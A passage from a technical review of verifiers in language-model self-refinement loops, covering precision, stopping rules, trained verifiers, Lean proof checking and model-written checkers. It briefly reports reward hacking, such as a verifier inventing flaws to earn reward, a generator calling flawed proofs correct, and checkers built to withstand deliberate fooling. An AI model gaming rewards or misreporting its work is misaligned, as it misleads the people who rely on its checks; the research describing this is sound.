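The share of answers accepted climbs steeply in both loops, so it is almost no help in telling which one is working. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is much more informative. If a discriminating verifier keeps rechecking the same unrepaired answers, precision falls, because the correct ones pass early and later acceptances are nearly all mistakes. Precision rises when revision produces new correct answers. If the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate (T equals F) and revision repairs nothing,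 precision stays at the generator's own accuracy in every round.

For each verifier, Wu and Raghunathan plotted precision against the share of solutions accepted. With the untrained verifier, more rounds did not improve precision. With the verifier they trained to find errors, precision rose as the loop accepted more solutions, and it was three to five times as high as with the untrained verifier at the same share accepted.

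Counting the answers that each round fixes and breaks shows the effect of revision. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports these counts for several methods on MATH500. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B revised its solutions in a single step, it turned 663 wrong answers into right ones and 357 right answers into wrong ones. When it wrote a critique before the correction, it fixed 244 and broke 258. The critique method produced more stable solutions, leaving the text unchanged in 69% of revisions compared with 23% for single-step revision, even though it broke more answers than it fixed.

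The counts can mislead. In two of the study's settings with a Gemma model, revision seemed to help a great deal, but mostly because it added a final answer in the required format, which only 37% to 41% of first attempts had ended with. Small samples are another problem. If 12 answers improve and 5 get worse, the difference could easily be luck, because a revision step with no real effect would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. If 24 improve and 10 get worse, the chance is about one in forty.

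A labelled sample also goes out of date. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, trained a model to explain driving decisions, using a judge's scores as the reward. Theirs was a training loop, not a refinement loop, but it can stall in the same way. To detect a stall, they compared two changes at each check:

discrepancy = | change in the judge's reward − change in performance on a fixed set |

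A separate judge with access to human annotations scored the model on a fixed set of 2,134 driving scenes that human experts had checked. When the discrepancy was large and performance had stopped improving, it was time to bring in people to correct the judge.

The first judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.72 on mostly ordinary scenes. On harder scenes, with explanations from the improved model, the correlation was 0.07. Both the scenes and the model had changed, so we can't attribute the drop to either alone. But someone who had validated the judge only at the start would have kept trusting its scores after they barely correlated with human scores.

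### Why the verifier's confidence cannot pick the best round

Labels are expensive, but the model's own confidence scores may be a poor substitute for them when choosing which version to keep. If the scores are inflated, the highest may belong to the version whose score is most inflated. To pick the best version reliably, the scores would have to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and a verifier in a stalled loop may be unable to do that.

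Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, tested this on a task where a model must draw a box around the part of a picture that a phrase describes, such as "the back of a zebra looking to the left". Qwen3-VL-4B drew a box, saw it in red on the picture and revised it twice. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the reference box was at least half of the total area the two covered. Without training for this loop, the model's accuracy fell from 79.6% for a single attempt to 17.0% for the final box.

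Tripathy and Krishnan then trained the model to correct its boxes, first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy on 505 test pictures for different ways of choosing one of the three boxes.

| Box that counts | Trained on examples | With reinforcement learning added |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| The last | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| The one at which the box almost stops moving | 68.5% | 75.6% |
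| The one the model is most confident in | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| The best one, chosen with the reference answer | 82.0% | 82.0% |

Only the rule in the last row beats a single attempt, and using it requires already knowing the answer. An earlier version of the paper reported only figures of this kind and concluded that the method worked. Some early self-correction studies made the same mistake by using the known answer to decide when to stop.

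The model's confidence in a box correlated only weakly, at about 0.22, with how well the box fitted. After reinforcement learning, the most confident choice was the best of the three boxes 84.6% of the time, whereas the first box was the best in 90% of cases. Neither the length of the phrase nor the shape of the boxes predicted when a later box would be better.

Even perfect confidence would also have helped only slightly, because the difference between 79.6% and 82.0% is about 12 pictures. The verifier was not the only problem, since the generator also made little use of the feedback. When Tripathy and Krishnan secretly drew the correct box on the picture in place of the model's own, the next box was hardly any better. The study used one small model and two revisions, and a separate verifier might do better than the model's own confidence.

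Confidence did no better as a signal to stop sampling in Bilal and colleagues' experiments. They tested ConMA, which ranks answers by the probabilities the model assigned to its own words and stops when one candidate remains. ConMA used about half the compute of their own method but was 1.2 to 9.5 percentage points less accurate at the largest budget.

### When another round is no longer worth its cost

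A loop can be worth stopping before it stalls completely. If the rates stay constant, the formula for accuracy from earlier gives the gain from round t:

gain = (1 − a) × a^(t − 1) × (Upp − Acc₀)

In the earlier example, accuracy starts at 10%, the limit Upp is 84% and a is 0.81. The first round gains 14 percentage points, the fifth 6, the tenth 2 and the twentieth about a quarter of a point. If a round is worth running only when it gains at least one percentage point, the loop should stop after round 13. This calculation uses measured accuracy, so it needs labels too.

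*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for three models, with each round improving quality less than the last while cost grew roughly linearly. It proves that, under assumptions based on those measurements, the best stopping rule uses the same threshold in every round. A well-chosen threshold beat the common practice of stopping after a fixed number of rounds. But if the threshold applies to a verifier's score, inflated scores will stop the loop too early.

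Another weakness of a fixed number of rounds is that harder problems may need more. Wu and Raghunathan trained a generator and a verifier for refinement, then measured how often at least one of several parallel loops had a correct answer. This share generally rose over the first ten rounds. With many parallel loops, it eventually peaked and declined, and the peak often came later on harder problems. A limit tuned on easy problems could therefore stop the loop while it is still improving on hard ones.

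The simplest rule that needs no labels is to stop when the text stops changing. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) had GPT-5.5 repeatedly revise abstracts from a machine-learning conference. Most of the edits came in the first few rounds, and later rounds changed the text only slightly. The paper suggests tracking the size of the edits and the length of the text, and stopping when both settle. This avoids useless revisions, but the text can settle as firmly on a wrong answer as on a right one.

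### Revising an answer or starting again

Once an answer has settled, the remaining budget can go to a fresh attempt. Adaptive Replay Refinement (ARR), a method by Bilal and colleagues, does this without using a verdict or confidence score. The model works on four solutions in parallel and must either correct each one or copy it exactly. It always chooses its most probable next word and sees only the question and the current solution, so once it copies a solution exactly, it would do the same if asked again. ARR then counts that solution's answer as a vote and starts a new solution in its place. When the budget runs out, ARR returns the most common answer.

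One problem is to identify the curve given by (x/2 − 3)² + y² = 10. It is an ellipse, because multiplying by 4 gives (x − 6)² + 4y² = 40, though the equation looks like a circle's. In one solution, the first draft and the next two revisions gave the answer "circle". The second revision derived the ellipse but went back to "circle" in its final lines. The third revision removed that ending and answered "ellipse", and the fourth copied it exactly. Stopping after two revisions would have kept the wrong answer. A majority vote over independent attempts also chose the wrong answer, by 34 votes to 27.

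ARR's advantage was smaller over whole benchmarks. With equal compute, it matched majority voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks, including MATH500, where it scored 84.6%. Majority voting did better on the other two, by up to 7.3 points. ARR uses much of its compute on revisions, so it collects about a sixth as many votes as majority voting. But it was faster on a MATH500 subset, taking a median of 78.5 seconds per question, against 176.5 for majority voting.

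Most of the gain in ARR came from starting again. Revising the first four solutions added at most 2.5 points, while replacing settled solutions with new ones added 3 to 6. Nearly half of all first revisions changed nothing. On a set of olympiad problems, stopping as soon as a revision left the final answer unchanged was 2.2 points more accurate than waiting for the whole text to settle, because it left more budget for new attempts.

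Whether revision was worth the compute depended on net repair, which is the number of answers fixed minus the number broken, divided by the number of revisions. Across combinations of model and benchmark, net repair had a correlation of 0.76 with ARR's advantage over majority voting. On average, ARR beat majority voting by 1.3 points when net repair was above 0.25% and trailed it by 8.7 points when net repair was negative. On a set of logic and spatial puzzles, majority voting beat ARR with all five models tested, by up to 20.4 points.

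Net repair counts the correct answers that revision spoils, which matters in ARR because no verifier keeps correct answers from being revised. In a loop that revises only rejected answers, a good verifier can make revision worthwhile even when net repair over all answers is negative. Fresh attempts are limited too. They run into the precision ceiling if a weak verifier chooses among them, and majority voting fails if the most common answer is wrong.

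### Planning from a small labelled pilot

A team with labels for some problems can use them to plan its whole budget. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, starts with a pilot in which each generator typically makes 8 to 64 attempts at every labelled problem and the verifier judges them. It uses the results to estimate how the chance of success varies between problems, how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers, and how much errors overlap between models or between repeated verdicts. It then predicts the success rate of each way to use the budget and picks the best one. The options include which models to use, how many attempts to make, how many verdicts to collect and how strict to be.

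Iyengar tested the plans on problems outside the pilot. In each setting, at least one version of the planner came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, but a version that used the same error rates for every problem fell 2.4 points short on software issues.

Every fixed rule in the comparison did badly in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because small budgets did not allow even one attempt. Always collecting nine verdicts per answer lost 3.8 points on graduate-level science questions.

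The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are poor. On MATH, its largest forecast error at each budget averaged 11.1 points, yet its choices were only 0.5 points worse than the best. Most of the error affected all the options alike, so it didn't change their order.

How strict the verifier should be depends on how many attempts the budget allows. In the experiment on software issues described earlier, filtering a single proposed fix lowered the success rate by about seven points, so the planner used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

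Iyengar also tested stopping at the first accepted answer on programming-contest problems. This used 5% to 25% less compute than making every planned attempt, with almost the same success rate. At the largest budget, it solved 15.2% of problems instead of 15.3% while using three quarters of the compute. Using the saved compute on problems that still had no accepted answer raised the success rate by 0.56 points on average. These figures come from simulations based on measured error rates, and wrong programs seldom pass the contest's public tests.

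This result applies to fresh attempts when the system would otherwise pick at random among accepted answers. A refinement loop, by contrast, might still correct a wrong answer that has passed once. SPLIT doesn't apply to planning revisions, because its formula assumes that attempts at a problem are independent. Measuring how often revisions repair wrong answers and keep right ones requires a separate pilot.

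### A procedure for practitioners

Someone running a refinement loop could combine these tests as follows:

1. Collect 100 to 200 problems with reliable answers that resemble the ones the loop will face, including some that the generator rarely solves. If nobody has reference answers for problems that hard, have experts grade a sample of solutions. Set half of the problems aside.
2. Run the loop on the other half for more rounds than you expect to need. Save every draft, verdict and critique, and keep judging and revising after an acceptance so that you can compare stopping rules later. Spend the same amount of compute on fresh attempts.
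3. For each round, record the average score, the accuracy, the share accepted, the precision, and the numbers of answers fixed and broken. Do this separately for easy and hard problems, because gains on the easy ones can hide a stall on the hard ones.
4. If scores rise and accuracy does not, work out T and F. When they are close together, the verdicts are at fault, and neither more rounds nor a stricter threshold will help much. When T is well above F, look at what happens to correctly rejected answers. If they stay wrong, the generator can't repair them with the critiques it receives.
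5. To confirm the cause, rerun a few rounds with correct verdicts from the reference answers and the same kind of critique. If accuracy now rises, a better verifier is worth paying for. If it stays flat, try more specific critiques, fresh attempts or a stronger generator.
6. Choose a stopping rule that uses only information available without the answers. Compare it with no revision at all and with fresh attempts at equal cost, then check the winner on the problems you set aside. Never report the best round for each problem as the loop's accuracy.
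7. In use, have someone check a random sample of accepted answers from time to time. Repeat the pilot whenever the generator, the prompts or the mix of problems changes.

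## Ways to restore the verifier's discriminative power

When the verifier stalls a loop, asking it for more verdicts helps only a little. To separate right answers from wrong ones more reliably, it needs information it lacks or doesn't use. Researchers have drawn that information from reference solutions, experts' grades, calculation tools, other models and programs that check proofs.

### Training on reference solutions

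Wu and Raghunathan observed that a reference solution often helps a model find a flaw. Their method, self-trained verification, builds on this by using two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. Both prompts contain the problem and an attempted solution, but only the teacher's includes the reference solution. The student learns to give the feedback the teacher would give, and after training it works without references.

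In each training step, the generator attempts a problem and the student writes a verdict and a critique. For every word the student writes, the training program compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to the possible next words, then adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. A second part of the training rewards the student when its verdict matches the known answer. The quantity to minimise is

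loss = average of D(V(· | x, y), V\*(· | x, y, y\*)) + λ × verdict loss

where x is the problem, y the attempted solution and y\* the reference. V and V\* are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the feedback, and λ sets the weight of the verdict reward. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

The table shows the share of correct solutions at the end of the loop. As before, "hardest" problems are those that Qwen3-8B never solved in its trial attempts, and "hard" problems are those it solved in fewer than 20% of those attempts.

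| Generator and verifier | Hardest maths | Hard maths | Hardest science | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | about 3% | 20.6% | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained verifier | 5.5% | 27.4% | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no verifier | 2.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 25.1% |

On the hardest science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 1.5% without a verifier and 21.0% with the trained one. Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times larger, scored 8.0% in a single attempt. Wu and Raghunathan conclude that the method removes a bottleneck common to many subjects. But the gain was much larger in science than in mathematics, possibly because a verifier trained on science solutions also learns scientific facts, which its critiques then pass on to the generator.

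Training the generator directly on the same mathematics problems helped more than training the verifier. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, Qwen3-8B solved 37.2% of the hard problems and 10.8% of the hardest on its first attempt. A trained verifier improved this stronger generator further. Verifiers also often take less compute to train because their outputs are shorter, and they can be smaller than the generator. A trained 4-billion-parameter verifier brought the original generator to 26.4% on the hard problems, almost as high as with the 8-billion-parameter verifier.

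Simpler kinds of training helped little or not at all. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped only slightly, perhaps because such a reward teaches it that a solution is wrong but not where the error is. Training the student to imitate critiques that the teacher had already written brought no gain. Wu and Raghunathan think this is because the student learns only to continue the teacher's text. In use it must continue its own text, and once its wording departs from the teacher's, it is working from text unlike any it was trained on.

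A better verifier still needs a generator that can use its critiques. Wu and Raghunathan took the generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it inside the loop, rewarding it when the final solution was correct. The table gives its average accuracy over the hard and hardest problems.

| Further training of the generator | First answer | After 20 rounds |
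|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, with its own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Nine of the 13 points gained after 20 rounds came without a trained verifier or any reference solution, although computing the reward still required known answers. A large part of the original stall therefore occurred because the generator had never learned to use feedback.

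Self-trained verification raises the limit on self-refinement but doesn't remove it. With the original generator, more than 94% of loops on the hardest mathematics problems still failed. The method needs training problems with known solutions, so on an open problem the verifier must rely on what it learned from solved ones. The teacher and student are also the same model, so the model learns little from a reference solution it cannot follow.

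### Experts' grades and repeated checks

Proof problems often have no final answer to compare with a reference, but experts can grade the proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a verifier with a reward of 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's.

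A verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while describing a flaw that isn't there. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the critiques too, and used those grades to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented flaw received little reward.

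The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the verifier's scores became no more accurate. The meta-verifier therefore made the critiques more truthful, which should help the generator repair proofs, but there is no sign that it reduced false acceptances. The rise in ratings may also be partly inflated, because the critiques were rated by the same kind of model whose approval was rewarded in training. Wu and Raghunathan tried a similar reward, with GPT-5.2 rating the critiques, and saw little effect. However, GPT-5.2 had not been trained on experts' grades of critiques, so this was not a full test of the idea.

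Shao and colleagues deal with false acceptances by accepting a proof only if it passes all 64 checks. Their search starts with 64 proofs of a problem and checks each one 64 times. It keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight of its critiques, preferring those that report a flaw. The model writes a revised proof for each pair, producing 512 new proofs per round. The search stops when a proof passes every check, or after 16 rounds.

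Huang and Yang require a proof to pass five checks. How much the extra checks help depends on how often a single check detects the flaw. The table assumes that every check of a given proof has the same chance of detecting it, independent of the other checks.

| Chance that one check notices the flaw | Chance of passing 5 checks | Chance of passing 64 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | practically zero |
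| 5% | 77% | 4% |
| 1% | 95% | 53% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

Sixty-four checks catch many flaws that five would miss, but no number of checks will catch a flaw that the verifier never detects. A large search also makes it more likely that some flawed proofs will pass by chance. If all 512 new proofs in a round contained a flaw that one check in twenty detects, about 19 of them would pass all 64 checks. Requiring a proof to pass every check can also reject correct proofs. A correct proof that draws an unfounded objection in 1% of checks has only a 53% chance of passing.

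The rule seems to have worked well on contest problems. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs and found complete solutions to five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from the 2024 Chinese olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human contestant scored 90. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model usually identified real flaws in its own proofs. These results are good evidence that the rule accepted few false proofs, but they cover only 24 problems, and Shao and colleagues report that the hardest olympiad problems remain difficult for the model.

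The generator was also trained to judge its own work. When asked to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The new reward weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the accuracy of the assessment at 0.24, so the generator received more reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and the most for fixing it. A worthless proof that it called perfect received nothing, the same proof with its flaws correctly described received up to 0.24, and a correct proof that it recognised as correct received up to 1.

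Experts could not grade every new proof, so an automated procedure replaced them in the last two rounds of training. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviewed every reported flaw. If enough reports held up, the proof received the lowest score any of the examinations had given. If none did, it counted as correct. Shao and colleagues found that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements. But a proof is also labelled correct if every check misses its flaw, and the next verifier then learns to accept that flaw. This training can teach the verifier to reliably notice flaws that it had noticed only occasionally, but it offers no way to discover flaws that the verifier always misses.

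Instead of training the verifier, Huang and Yang prompt it to check every step of a solution and forbid it to fix the solution. After a critical error, the verifier skips the steps that depend on it but still checks independent parts of the proof. After a gap in the justification, it assumes the missing result and continues, so it can still find later mistakes. If an unfounded objection remains after the optional review of the critique, the generator can rewrite the disputed step more clearly.

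The pipeline also did well on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after Huang and Yang had released their code. In an independent evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline and 57.7% without it, which corresponds to third and 92nd place among 434 human participants. The pipeline gives the model no outside information, so a strong model must already be able to find many of its own errors when given enough calls and careful instructions.

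### Calculation tools

A verifier that can run programs doesn't have to do long calculations in text. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, trained Qwen3-4B to check solutions with Python. The verifier works forward through each solution, testing whether each step justifies the next. It also works backward from the final answer, testing whether it meets every condition of the problem. The backward check is meant to catch solutions that are consistent at every step but ignore a condition or leave out a necessary part of the proof.

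The verifier learned first from written checks whose verdicts matched the known answers, then through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. When the trained verifier chose among 128 answers to each MATH500 problem, accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 72.4% for the original Qwen3-4B. The headline improvement of 25.2 points comes from comparing the trained verifier with a weaker reward model. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the trained verifier selected 16 correct answers and the original model selected 11.

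In a refinement loop, nearly all the gain came in the first round. On MATH500, the generator started at 47% accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues report 84.2%, 89.2% and 89.8% after one, two and three rounds. However, their counts of corrected and spoiled answers imply 88.0% after the first round, so the later rounds probably added less than two points. On AIME, accuracy fell from 40% after the first round to 33% after the third, a loss of two problems. By then, the loop had also reached 33% with an ordinary 14-billion-parameter reasoning model as the verifier.

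The size of the first jump suggests that the verifier could solve many problems that the generator could not, so its critiques may have passed on parts of the solution. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence about a model judging problems at the limit of its own ability.

Python calculates correctly, but the verifier must still choose the right calculation and interpret the result. Python can therefore lower F for arithmetic slips while leaving it high for mistaken approaches. Most of the improvement did not depend on Python. A version without it did much better than the original model, and the full version ran code fewer than twice per solution on average. The two-way check used about 8,300 tokens per solution, more than three times as many as an ordinary check.

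### Combining different verifiers

Verifiers from different model families are useful because they make somewhat different mistakes. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combines 33 reward models and prompted judges in a system called Weaver, which gives more weight to the verifiers that seem more accurate.

If the verifiers' errors are independent, Bayes' rule applies to each verdict in turn. Let T be the fraction of correct answers a verifier accepts, and F the fraction of wrong answers it accepts. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by T/F, and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − T)/(1 − F). Suppose three verifiers each have T = 0.9 and F = 0.2, and pass@1 is 5%. If one accepts an answer, the answer has a 19% chance of being correct. If all three accept it, the chance is 83%. But if all three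 make exactly the same mistakes, the chance stays at 19%.

Weaver estimates T and F mostly without labels, by measuring how often the verifiers agree. With independent errors, two verifiers should both accept an answer with probability

πT₁T₂ + (1 − π)F₁F₂

where π is the share of answers that are correct. A small labelled sample, often just five to ten questions, gives an estimate of π. The 33 verifiers form 528 pairs, and Weaver looks for the values of T and F that best fit all the observed rates of agreement. It first discards verifiers that appear uninformative.

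Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and the verifier Weaver chose one. On MATH500, Weaver's choices were correct 93.4% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a majority vote; a perfect verifier would have reached 98.6%. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, Weaver reached 72.1% and a majority vote 47.4%, while a perfect verifier would have reached 81.0%. To reduce the computation needed, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single model with 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's scores, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy.

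Iyengar's tests of top-score selection, described earlier, used published Weaver scores. Choosing the top-scoring answer worked well on MATH-500, but on GPQA that answer was correct only about 43% of the time. The two studies used different versions of Llama, and Iyengar's 646 GPQA questions were not the Diamond set, but neither difference clearly explains the gap of almost 30 points between their GPQA results.

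Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explored fitting separate weights for easier and harder questions, sorted by the measured share of correct answers. A deployed system would not know that share. If the 72.1% depends on this sorting, it overstates how well Weaver could do on new questions, but the cause of the discrepancy is still unknown.

Combining verifiers raises the precision ceiling only to the extent that their errors differ. Shared mistakes are a particular problem for Weaver because it estimates verifiers' accuracy from how much they agree. If many verifiers accept the same plausible wrong answer, the method can overestimate their accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that adding verifiers brought diminishing gains because their biases coincided on hard examples. Weaver also had trouble on AIMO 2024, a difficult mathematics set where few of the answers were correct.

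### Proof checkers

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and ranked the signals that guide self-improvement, from formal verifiers as the strongest to a model's assessment of itself as the weakest. They observe that systems have improved most where the signal was strongest. The best-known formal verifier for mathematics is Lean, a programming language in which people and models can write theorems and proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules and from results it has already checked.

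For the theorem as written in Lean, F is therefore zero, and success rises with coverage towards 100%. Suppose p, the chance that one attempt produces a complete formal proof, is 0.1%. With the fairly good verifier from the earlier examples, success levels off at 0.45% however many answers the generator writes. With Lean, success reaches 63% after 1,000 attempts and over 99.9% after 10,000. Long searches work because Lean rejects the failed proofs, however many there are. A lemma that has passed Lean's check can also be stored in a memory bank and safely reused without proving it again.

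Lean removes the verifier's limit for the formal statement, but the generator's limit remains. If p is zero and revisions never repair a failed proof, more searching won't help. Writing for Lean can also make p smaller, because the generator must spell out every step even when its idea is correct. Shao and colleagues note that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal proofs, needed intensive computation to reach silver-medal level at the 2024 olympiad. Better informal reasoning has since made such searches more productive. Another formal system, Seed-Prover, solved five of the six olympiad problems in 2025.

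The AI proofs of 2026 show how far a search can go when a computer can check the result. In September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). The final proof passed a computer check, whatever mistakes the agents made along the way. In October, the proof checker Lean also verified an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some problems are for computers (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026).

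Written proofs lack this protection. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three the next day over a sign error (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, Retraction Watch, October 2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check (*...and the proof is checked in Lean*, Xena Project, November 2026). If the three withdrawn papers had no such code, no proof checker could have caught the error. If any of them did, the wrong sign must have been in the formal statement or its definitions, or only in the written version, because Lean would have rejected a false step.

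### When the formal statement is wrong

A proof checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the translation can contain errors. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these errors into 28 types, including missing conditions, reversed logic and confused mathematical objects.

Some errors come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0 and "n − (n + 1) = 0" is a provable theorem, although in ordinary arithmetic the left-hand side is −1. A statement with a mistake like this is still valid Lean code, and the proof check will not detect that it means something other than what its writer intended.

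Wang and colleagues had a language model insert errors into correct formal statements, producing about 70,000 faulty versions. Roughly four in five still compiled, meaning Lean accepted them as well-formed. Experts have also found formal statements in miniF2F and ProofNet, two widely used benchmarks for formal mathematics, that don't match the original problems.

A faulty statement may be impossible to prove, in which case the search fails. It may also be much easier than the original problem, and then a longer search is more likely to find a proof that doesn't solve the original problem. F is therefore no longer zero when measured against the original problem.

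Even so, the remaining task is much smaller, because a mathematician can check one statement and its definitions before the search begins instead of reading thousands of proofs afterwards. This works only if the statement stays fixed. If the generator is allowed to rewrite it on every attempt, each new version may be the wrong statement to prove.

Models can help with this check, but they are not sound verifiers. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether a formal statement matches the original and to identify and correct any error. Its verdicts had an F1 score of 0.88, and it located the error in 75% of cases and corrected it in 73%. The same process inserted the errors in the training and test data, so mistakes that arise naturally may be harder to find.

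### Checkers that models write

Many tasks, such as changing a customer's booking or repairing software, cannot be stated in Lean. For these, a model can write a program that checks the result. The program applies its rules consistently, but the rules may be wrong.

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checkers for 222 tasks, given the instructions and the working environment but no correct solution. Yin and colleagues then ran each checker on hidden test cases, 4,993 in all, which included several valid ways to complete each task, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the checker. The table shows four of the models, with T/F calculated from the published rates.

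| Model that wrote the checkers | T | F | T/F |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.67 | 0.05 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.57 | 0.04 | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 0.18 | 2 |

Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra had almost the same balanced accuracy, but acceptance by one of Terra's checkers was much stronger evidence that a solution was correct. Across all 19 models, the share of correct solutions that checkers accepted (T) ranged from 0.21 to 0.70, and the share of wrong solutions they accepted (F) ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. The checkers therefore rejected wrong solutions far more reliably than they accepted right ones.

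These averages hide differences between tasks. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. For such a task, T and F are both zero, so the verdicts carry no information, and a refinement loop would keep revising correct work until its budget ran out. These checkers also lower the average F, so it understates how often the other checkers accept wrong solutions. If 30% of checkers reject everything and the average F is 0.05, the others accept about 7% of wrong solutions.

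One task was to submit a credit-card application and record why a customer wanted to close an account. GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker with a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless query that the task allowed. The checker rejected all nine valid solutions because each included that query. Before submitting the checker, the model had tested it only on a solution without the query, and even that test had failed because the model had used up its allowance for running code.

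Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high did not solve the problem and changed its overall score by about one point or less. The surrounding software had a larger effect. Compared with the common test setup, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 12 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27 points lower in OpenAI's Codex.

The benchmarks' existing checkers had faults too. Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their initial 267 tasks because of confirmed defects. In 35 of those 45, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Such a checker can accept work it never tested, and a long search will tend to find it.

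Yin and colleagues recommend testing whether a checker accepts a correct solution and other permitted ones. If the generator cannot solve a task, there may be no correct solution to test with. An easier version of the task with a confirmed solution could at least expose a checker that rejects everything.
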